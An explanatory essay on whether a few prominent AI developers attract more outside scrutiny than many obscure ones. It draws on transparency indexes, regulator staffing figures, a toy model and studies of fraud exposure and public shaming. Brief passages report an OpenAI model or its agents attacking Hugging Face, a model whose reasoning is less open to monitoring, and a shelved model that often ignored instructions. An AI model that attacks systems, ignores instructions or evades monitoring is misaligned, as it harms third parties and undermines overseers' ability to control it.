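# Do a Few Prominent AI Firms Attract More Scrutiny than Many Small Ones?

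## The claim, its premises and what counts as scrutiny

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics of this concentration (the degree to which a few firms account for most of an activity) mostly worry about innovation, consumers and political power. Some also worry that when so few firms do the work, too few outsiders may be able to see what they do. An opposing argument holds that concentration increases scrutiny, because a few famous firms attract reporters, legislators, regulators and plaintiffs. In a fragmented field, where many firms each hold a small share of the activity, this argument predicts that most firms would go unexamined until they did damage.

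### Who the leading developers are

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten US firms do this. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) names six firms that had driven the US AI field for years: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

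Newer counts of the leading AI developers range from two to thirteen, depending on how strictly each source defines the group. El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio* (2026), a Spanish newspaper guide from June, lists thirteen leading developers of generative AI: six from the United States, six from China and one from the European Union. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Europe's Mistral. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, an article from October, describes a race among four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives the narrowest count, calling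 the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. A reasonable summary is about ten firms worldwide, with two to four of them in front.

The list of nine is the most useful of these because the institute explained how it chose the companies. It considered rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of models, on 11 April 2026, and whether each company was still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although DeepSeek had no model near the top ten at the time. So even a careful list of leading developers depends partly on whom its compilers decide to watch.

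In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, von Thun (2023) argued that there are so few prominent AI firms because hardly any company has the necessary cloud infrastructure, advanced chips, data and expertise. He expected the pool to shrink. He also cited Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. If he is right about the effect of such deals, counting company names overstates the number of independent firms.

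### Three grades of scrutiny

Scrutiny here means examination of a firm by outsiders: journalists, legislators, regulators, courts, independent evaluators and rival firms. Its forms differ greatly in strength, and much of the disagreement about whether AI firms are "heavily scrutinised" comes from treating them as equivalent.

The weakest form of scrutiny is attention, which a firm receives when people talk about it. The institute's index counts mostly as attention, because seven experts graded the nine companies largely from public material, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify the companies' claims about themselves.

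Access is a stronger form of scrutiny, in which outsiders examine a firm's documents, staff or systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to IBTimes Australia. Those are pledges, but New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will make one modest form of access compulsory. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

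The third grade of scrutiny is consequence, where a firm must change what it does, pay money or stop. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

A firm can receive a great deal of one grade of scrutiny and little of the next. The Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to all nine companies in its index and received answers from five: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. For the first time since the index began, Elon Musk's xAI did not answer, though it is one of the most discussed AI firms. Official interest can also fail to lead to regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier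 AI but had not done so by the time of writing.

The best data on how openness relates to fame come from an annual index that scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and use of their models. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. IBM came first with 95, and the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. All three sell mainly to businesses, and most people wouldn't name any of them as a leader in AI. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major American companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. On that reading, attention keeps companies from disclosing very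 little but doesn't lead them to disclose much more. Disclosure is also weaker than access, because companies choose what goes into the documents they publish.

### Prominence, size and concentration

Prominence is how widely the public and officials know a firm. Size is measured by revenue, spending, staff or users. Concentration describes a whole field. In AI today the three mostly occur together, except in some hard cases, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another.

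The first case is a single secret government project, which would concentrate all development in one place without the prominence that the counter-case relies on to attract scrutiny. Reporters can't investigate a project they have never heard of, and nobody can sue over it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an open version of such a project, a US-led public–private partnership that would take frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It adds that this body would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts, which means that scrutiny would have to be built in. Military use of commercial models already raises part of the same problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know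 how the system had been used. Anthropic is prominent enough that its chief executive was questioned, but the information was held by a customer that keeps its operations secret.

If five powerful laboratories dominated AI but nobody had heard of them, journalists would not investigate them, even though their work was dangerous. California's SB 53 uses a revenue threshold, so it would spare them most of its duties if they had wealthy investors and nothing to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover them because it applies to firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That threshold depends on a figure officials can look up rather than on prominence, which suggests that fame is only one way to direct scrutiny at the right firms, and perhaps not the best.

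In the last case, three famous firms share a field with two hundred obscure ones. Outsiders may know the three well, but how reassuring that is depends on coverage, the share of the field's total risk that outsiders examine. Coverage could be high if the three carry nine-tenths of the risk, but if the two hundred carry half of it, that half goes unexamined however good the reporting on the three. Size is only a rough guide to those shares. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models differ immensely in how people use them and how they eventually affect the public. Its reason for a threshold based on staff numbers is that small companies may lack the people to comply, which concerns the burden of compliance and does not imply that a small company's model is harmless.

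### The six premises

Put together, the argument that a few prominent firms get better scrutiny than many obscure ones rests on six premises.

1. Outside watchers have limited time, and each firm takes time to understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan come close to stating this outright. Even if money were no object, they write, legislators and regulators will be short of time, attention and technical competence in this field, and spreading those thinly would be a mistake. They use the point to argue for rules aimed at large developers. They do not argue that there should be fewer developers.

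2. Watchers spend that time on prominent firms. New York's registration rule applies to every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, yet a trade-press article on it, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, has two names in its headline, OpenAI and Anthropic. The trouble with testing this premise on AI is that fame and capability overlap so much. The Future of Life Institute started from a capability leaderboard and arrived at mostly familiar names, so a watcher who cared nothing for fame might pick nearly the same firms.

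3. Outsiders examine little-known firms late, usually after harm. Corrigan gives an example of lateness: American policymakers began to recognise the danger of technological surprise when Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released products that rivalled American ones. What woke them was a competitor's success, however, and the claim about harm needs cases of its own.

4. The prominent firms carry most of the risk, and rules on them do not push it elsewhere. The first half may be true now and false later. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) itself contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. In its model of AI progress each further increase in scale buys less, so the advantage of very large models over modest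 ones shrinks, and actors with little money or computing power may end up with capabilities close to the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread this way, regulating the big developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they say they have no very good answer for the remainder. The second half of the premise concerns displacement, the movement of an activity from closely watched firms to less watched ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind other developers, open or closed. That leaves room for displacement without showing that any has happened.

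5. The prominent firms cannot use their power to blunt the scrutiny they attract. Here von Thun is the plainest opponent. He expects AI giants to turn economic weight into regulatory influence, trading on their perceived expertise to get rules watered down or to steer policymakers toward remote dangers such as human extinction. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, the bending of rules or rule-makers to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. He was writing in 2023 and reasoning largely from the earlier record of the big technology companies, so his article is better evidence of a mechanism than of its strength in AI. The suspicion has lasted: when the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, critics called it a cartel.

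6. What outsiders gain exceeds what is lost when fewer rivals watch one another. *Who Can Say No?* favours what governance theorists call a polycentric arrangement, with several partly independent centres that each hold some lever and keep an eye on the rest. Fewer developers means fewer such centres. Corrigan adds that a few developers building nearly identical systems tend to share vulnerabilities and blind spots. His historical example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, whose laboratories had invented the answering machine and the speakerphone. The company held them back for fear of hurting its own business, and this came to light through an antitrust settlement in 1956. AT&T was hardly an obscure firm.

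### Three different conclusions

People who accept some of these premises often infer that because each firm gets more scrutiny, more of the risk gets examined, and that the firms therefore behave better. Each of these two inferences needs its own evidence.

If the people who scrutinize AI firms have limited time and prefer famous names, prominent firms will each receive more scrutiny, however risk is distributed. Researchers can check this by counting the articles, hearings, evaluators' hours or documents obtained for each firm in concentrated and fragmented fields. The grade of scrutiny they count matters, because a thousand articles based on the same press release add attention but no access.

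Showing that more of the risk gets examined also requires knowing how risk is spread across firms, including those nobody has examined. The safety index grades nine companies, but even careful grading can't show what share of the world's AI risk those nine carry. To estimate that share, researchers would have to sample obscure firms deliberately or work backward from harms, which finds only the risks that have already caused harm.

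Better behaviour is the hardest to establish, and the AI record so far is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a dangerous limit, some of them citing what competitors might do. The press noticed, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Disclosure also fell, with the average transparency score dropping from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, OpenAI's by 14 points and Meta's by 29. The two years are not strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies in between.

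Yet the four companies that weakened their pledges also hold the top four places in the safety index, while the institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Only companies that made pledges can be caught weakening them. The ranking also does not prove that scrutiny improved the leaders. They differ from the rest in money and in the laws that apply to them, and the index partly rewards openness, since one of its 37 indicators is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Better evidence would come from tracking the same firm before and after outsiders gained access to it, or from comparing firms that are alike except in how closely outsiders examine them.

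## Why limited attention favours a field of few firms

Before outsiders can find anything wrong at an AI company, they have to learn how it trains and tests its models, who can stop a release, and which of its published claims they can check. Much of this differs between companies, so an official who knows OpenAI well still has a lot to learn about Mistral. When few people do this work, every extra company takes time they could have spent looking for problems. Three policy papers from 2025 support this first premise, although none was written to defend concentration.

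### The argument from scarce expertise

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the case for focusing on a few firms by asking what should bring an AI developer under a safety law. Many proposals use the amount of computing that went into training a model. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold covers more developers every year, and officials have to divide their attention among companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Companies also gain a reason to keep their models just below the threshold. Officials might then audit training runs to catch them, which would use up scarce expertise without making anyone safer. A trigger based on the company, such as their $1 billion spending threshold, keeps the number of covered developers small. It also makes cheating easier to spot, since officials would probably notice if a well-known laboratory split its budget among subsidiaries.

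In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that because only a few firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law without a massive near-term boost in state capacity", meaning that a government can see fairly easily who is doing what. He expects the state to have much more trouble with smaller developers, but thinks officials can learn what those developers will soon be able to do by watching the leaders. He estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much in a year, which gives officials roughly a year's notice. Ball also co-wrote the other paper, so the two are not fully independent opinions.

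Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds the same reliance on a short list of companies in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model qualifies if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it does, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. These rules don't settle which of the world's many models officials should examine in the first place. Caputo infers that regulators have tacitly relied on having only a few leading companies to follow. When OpenAI makes a new model, for example, the Commission can simply decide that the extra duties apply to it.

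This is his reading of how officials think, and he cites no official who admits it. It does fit a Croatian news report, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, in which the head of the responsible EU unit said early in 2026 that his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models. A unit of a few dozen people can only do that if there are few such providers.

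Caputo then asks what would happen if many firms reached the frontier. In his scenario, models stop improving with larger runs of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and which has used the most computing. The leaders would stall and others would catch up. The leaders would also need fewer chips, so chips would get cheaper for everyone else. Researchers would leave to found their own laboratories, and investors would spread their money across many of them. Caputo expects regulators to find such a field harder to monitor, and he sees some risk that it would overwhelm even Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. He adds that a new bottleneck, such as chips for running models, could keep the field small. There are still only about ten leading developers worldwide.

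Caputo also suggests ways to stretch a regulator's time. There are probably fewer routes to better AI than there are companies, so officials could watch lines of research for breakthroughs. They could also examine similar models as a group, or automate tests so that running them on one more system takes little extra work. China has kept a registry of algorithms since 2021, which Caputo takes as a sign that its government believes it can track very large numbers of systems. He doesn't recommend keeping the field small on purpose, and warns that regulators who tried to preserve or recreate a bottleneck could concentrate the industry artificially and open the way to regulatory capture.

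### A toy model

None of the three papers puts numbers on the argument. The toy model below does, though its figures are illustrative and come from no data. Suppose that all outside watchers together have 10,000 hours a year, and that they need 400 hours to understand a firm before they can find anything there. If they divide their time equally among n firms, the useful hours at each firm are

h = 10,000/n − 400

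and the chance of finding a given problem at that firm is

1 − e^(−h/1000).

The second formula gives diminishing returns. The probability of finding the problem in the first 1,000 useful hours is 0.63, and it is the same for each further 1,000 hours if the problem has not yet been found.

| Field | Firms watched | Useful hours at each watched firm | Chance of finding a problem at a watched firm | Average over all firms |
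|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 firms | 5 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 firms | 20 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 firms | 8 | 850 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 20 firms | 5 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With twenty firms instead of five, the watchers have a quarter as much total time for each firm but only a sixteenth as much useful time, because they must first spend 400 hours learning about each one. With twenty-five firms, they would spend the whole year learning and find nothing.

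Watchers who face twenty equally risky firms therefore do better if they ignore most of them. They find twice as many problems by watching only five firms as by watching all twenty, even though the other fifteen then have no chance of being caught. The best choice on these numbers is to watch eight or nine firms, which raises the average chance of being caught to 0.23. That is still far below the 0.80 that watchers achieve with the same hours when there are only five firms, and this gap is the claimed advantage of a concentrated field.

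The gap depends on every firm being equally dangerous. If the five watched firms account for 90% of the risk, the watchers find 0.9 × 0.80, or about 72%, of all problems weighted by risk, whether the remaining 10% is spread across fifteen small firms or fifteen hundred. That share falls to 40% if the five account for only half the risk, and to 8% if the watchers choose badly and their five account for a tenth.

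### How many watchers there are

The official bodies that examine frontier AI are small. In the EU, this is the job of the Commission's AI Office, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents and access to models and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to the official count in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press counts of the people who supervise the most powerful models are slightly lower, with 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the office, but the number is so close to the others that AP may have been counting the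 same team.

The EU therefore has roughly four officials for each leading developer. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, says the work will probably need more than 150 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, including a loan, and reported that Britain's AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The British headcount is less certain, but an undated opinion piece in the European Business Review puts it at over 150, which would leave CAISI with perhaps fifty people.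 By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had also stopped publishing its research. Other watchers therefore can't build on what its staff have learned, which wastes scarce hours.

On these figures the three bodies have roughly 250 people between them, though some do research or write standards and don't examine companies. That is still far more than the toy model assumes, since its 10,000 hours amount to about six full-time employees. The EU unit alone has about 61,000 hours, at 1,700 working hours a person. With that budget and no other change, the formula gives a 0.93 chance of finding a given problem at each of twenty firms, so fragmentation hardly matters.

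That result is a reason to doubt the 400 hours, which is only ten weeks of one person's time. If understanding a frontier developer takes 2,400 hours, and searching it is also six times slower, a budget of 60,000 hours gives the same results as in the table. The 2,400 hours is a guess, but seventeen months of one official's work does not seem excessive for a company that keeps changing its models. The case for few firms holds only if understanding each one takes a large share of the watchers' total time, and the staffing figures give only that total.

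### What could change the result

Public alarm might enlarge the budget. Giving each of twenty firms the 1,600 useful hours that each of five firms received would take 40,000 hours in total, four times the original budget. If governments hired in proportion to the number of firms, fragmentation would not reduce the scrutiny each firm gets.

The American record so far is discouraging. In July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was. He thought the office would need about $100 million a year. His own bill offered $20 million, and he had earlier withdrawn an amendment for the larger sum, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's appropriation had been $10 million for three years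 running, and ABC News was still reporting that figure in November. Budgets can take more than four months to change, so a later increase is still possible.

Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that expertise in government would stay scarce even if money were plentiful, and there is good evidence for this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the same hearing that experts in testing models could easily earn more in private companies. Dagens PS attributes the EU's slow recruitment to its rigid pay scales. Some public bodies have also grown partly by hiring from others. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to AISI. To add watchers from outside government, Ball proposes that the state license competing private bodies to certify developers, who would volunteer for this in return for protection from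 lawsuits over customers' misuse.

The size of firms matters as much as the size of the budget. The toy model assumes that every firm takes 400 hours to understand, but a company with many products and research teams surely takes longer than a start-up. Suppose that each of the five firms is four times as large as each of the twenty and takes 1,600 hours to understand. The chance of finding a given problem then drops from 0.80 to 0.33. If a large firm also takes four times as long to search, the chance drops to 0.10, the same as with twenty small firms. In that case, examining one large firm takes as much work as examining four small ones, so concentration saves the watchers no time. The advantage of having few firms comes entirely from work that doesn't grow with the size of the firm, such as negotiating access, learning who makes decisions and building up contacts among the staff.

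Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than limited time. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments can't see into frontier AI even though few companies build it, because trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover most of what matters. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but academic and public researchers cannot reproduce the largest models. This objection considerably weakens Ball's claim about legibility. Knowing the companies' names helps officials decide whom to ask, but they may still find nothing after spending 400 hours on public material.

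Hadfield's remedy is a national registry in which developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so they would do much of the monitoring. Such a registry would help most in a field of many small firms. If it cut the time needed to understand a firm from 400 hours to 100, the chance of finding a problem would rise from 0.10 to 0.33 with twenty firms, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 with five.

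Some checks need hardly any preparation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. An official can see that a summary is missing without knowing anything else about the company, so a small office can check dozens of firms for missing summaries, but it can't judge the quality of a company's safety tests this way.

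Finally, a few watchers looking at a few firms may all miss the same thing. Suppose the five firms share a flaw. If five teams search independently, each with a 0.80 chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on the same tests, so that they succeed or fail together, that chance is 1 in 5. More hours don't help when the tests can't detect the flaw, and a concentrated field has fewer rivals who might have noticed it.

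The results of scrutiny seem to depend on who does it. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI, the American office, may have found some that the companies did not list. Watchers can also all focus on whatever is in the news. Dagens PS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement effort on cybersecurity and loss of control, because it should not let headlines determine which risks it examines.

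## Journalists: whom they investigate and whether exposure changes other firms

Reporters have no legal duty to examine any particular AI company, and editors want stories about companies their readers recognise. If watchers spend their time on prominent firms, as the second premise holds, the pattern should be clearer among journalists than among officials. The most detailed evidence is about corporate fraud.

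### How corporate frauds came to light

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them, then excluded foreign and smaller companies, suits that judges had dismissed, and settlements under $3 million, which companies often pay just to end a weak case. The frauds are called "alleged" because companies almost never admit wrongdoing when they settle.

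To find out who first exposed each fraud, the three economists read about 800 news articles per case. A research assistant and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, and the economists reviewed every case again a year later. They credited the press only when reporters had uncovered the story themselves. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive most accounts name as the whistleblower, because the scandal was already breaking when her information came out. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure they had identified.

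Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds, and the table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines, with a cap on the largest so that Enron and a few others don't dominate the results.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
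| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Only the media's share rises sharply with the weighting. The median fraud they exposed cost $145.5 million in settlements and fines, compared with $34 million for all 152 frauds. Press coverage may itself push settlements up, but it can't explain why the companies the media exposed were also larger. Their median assets in the year before exposure were $11.4 billion, compared with $4.3 billion for the whole group.

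Reporters also seem to gain from such stories. Dyck and colleagues followed the careers of 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud and 154 other journalists in similar jobs at the same publications. Within a year, 18% of the 17 had been promoted and none had moved to a worse job, compared with 10% and 12% of the others. After three years the promotion rates were almost the same (24% and 22%), but only 6% of the 17 had moved to a worse job, compared with 26% of the others. Exposing a fraud therefore protected careers more than it advanced them. But 6% of 17 people is one person, and Dyck and colleagues warn against making too much of these figures.

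They conclude that journalists have such incentives "only for very large frauds in very famous companies". The figures on assets and settlements support this, but they measure size. Fame usually goes with size, but the study didn't measure it directly. The career data don't quite support the conclusion, because they don't compare reporters who exposed famous companies with reporters who exposed obscure ones.

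The sample contains no company with less than $750 million in assets, so it can explain why a big company is worth a reporter's time but not how often fraud at a small one escapes notice. An appendix offers a limited comparison with another researcher's sample of companies that the SEC had sanctioned. The median company in SEC samples of this kind had a market value of about $262 million, against $3.5 billion in the main study. The company itself was the source of the information in 71% of those SEC cases, but in only 32% of the main study's cases. Outsiders apparently discover less at smaller companies, although the two samples also contain different kinds of misconduct, and neither includes undiscovered fraud.

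Some publications specialise in less famous companies. Ten of the eleven frauds that daily newspapers exposed appeared in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times, but trade publications, including Inside Radio and the Cancer Letter, exposed four of the twenty media cases. If AI had two hundred developers, it would probably have more publications like these. Dyck and colleagues found that the media's unweighted share of cases grew after the scandals of 2001 and 2002. They suggest that reporters pursued smaller cases because readers had become more interested in fraud, and expected this to fade.

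### What reporters have found at AI companies

Reporters follow OpenAI closely enough to treat individual resignations as news. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams, and cites further reporting by the Financial Times and Wired. Platformer ran *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* as an exclusive even though the team had only seven members, while an obscure start-up could close a team that size without any reporter noticing.

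Two investigations led to clear changes. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. She then published company documents setting out the terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A Senate inquiry followed.

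In both cases the reporter had a document that the company couldn't deny, and the company could easily fix the problem by dropping a rule. Neither condition held in September 2026, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Researchers read such a model's written reasoning to learn why it acts as it does, and OpenAI staff had used this reasoning to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

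The Wall Street Journal described what followed in an article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he too worried about an industry race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating who had leaked the information. If the report was right, changing course would have meant giving up a more capable design, a much bigger sacrifice than deleting a paragraph from a rulebook.

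Sometimes a company has already acted by the time reporters find out. Late in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* adds that the company had judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. The public learned something important about OpenAI's internal tests from the coverage, but those tests had already led the company to shelve the model.

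Counts of AI incidents may be no better than news coverage at showing which companies cause trouble, because the people who compile them depend heavily on the press. In August 2026 news reports claimed that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged the story in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI disputed the story, as Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports. The OECD entry is therefore based on a contested report about how one company organises its staff.

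The effect on such counts can be large. Suppose reporters report half of all incidents at famous companies and one in fifty at obscure ones. If both groups have the same number of incidents, the famous companies will have 25 times as many entries. These proportions are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones without knowing about the incidents that reporters missed. A long list of entries under OpenAI's name is good evidence that people watch OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that it causes more harm than companies with no entries.

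### Whether exposing one company changes the others

In the toy model, watchers with twenty firms to monitor did best by ignoring most of them, and the ignored firms ran no risk of exposure. If bad publicity for one company also makes its peers behave better, fragmentation does less damage than the model implies.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found a strong effect of this kind in workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about facilities whose penalties for breaking safety rules passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Two of OSHA's ten regions had done this since 2002. Facilities just above the cutoff should differ little from those just below it, apart from the publicity, so Johnson could separate the effect of the press release from the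 effect of the violation.

After OSHA issued a press release about a company's violations, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected facility by 48%, so the reduction among neighbouring companies was about one and a half times what a direct inspection would achieve. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

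Local news coverage made the releases more effective, but companies improved safety only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers a stronger position to demand changes, and employers improve safety to avoid a costly response from them.

This finding is awkward for the argument for concentration. OSHA chose which facilities to publicise by the size of the penalty, not by how well known they were. The effect also came from many ordinary workplaces near one another, which resemble a fragmented field more than a race between a few large firms. A press release costs the same whether it could deter five nearby firms or fifty. However, OSHA was publicising problems its inspectors had found inside the facilities, whereas reporters who cover AI companies usually have to find the problems without that access.

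AI companies have few unions, but their researchers are scarce and can find other work, which has freed some to speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger of AI, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI afterwards endorsed a slower pace of development. An outside report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face had alarmed Coxon. Exposure of one company thus influenced an employee at another, much as Johnson's account would predict, though several other things were also pushing the executives towards endorsing a slower pace.

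The only close test in AI itself is less encouraging. In 2017 researchers tested how well face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women. They used photographs of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers warned the companies privately in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

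| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Even IBM, which improved least for this group, cut its error rate from about 35% to 17%. The three companies did not have the test photographs in the meantime, so they could not simply have tuned their software to pass. Biometric Update's *new facial biometric bias study from buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports error rates for the same group of 31% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which had not been named.

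This study shows that six months of publicity had not brought Amazon or Kairos to the level of the companies named in the audit, even though Kairos had joined the public discussion of the results. People often cite it as proof that the named companies improved more than the others, but it can't establish that. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start.

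Amazon's result is especially relevant because Amazon is one of the most famous companies in the world. Megvii was little known to Western consumers, yet its overall error fell the most of the three. Prominence doesn't explain that pattern, but a published score with the company's name on it might. Scoring an obscure company also takes little effort when, as here, anyone with a developer's account can run the test. Such an account is much less useful for finding out how a company trains its models or treats its safety staff.

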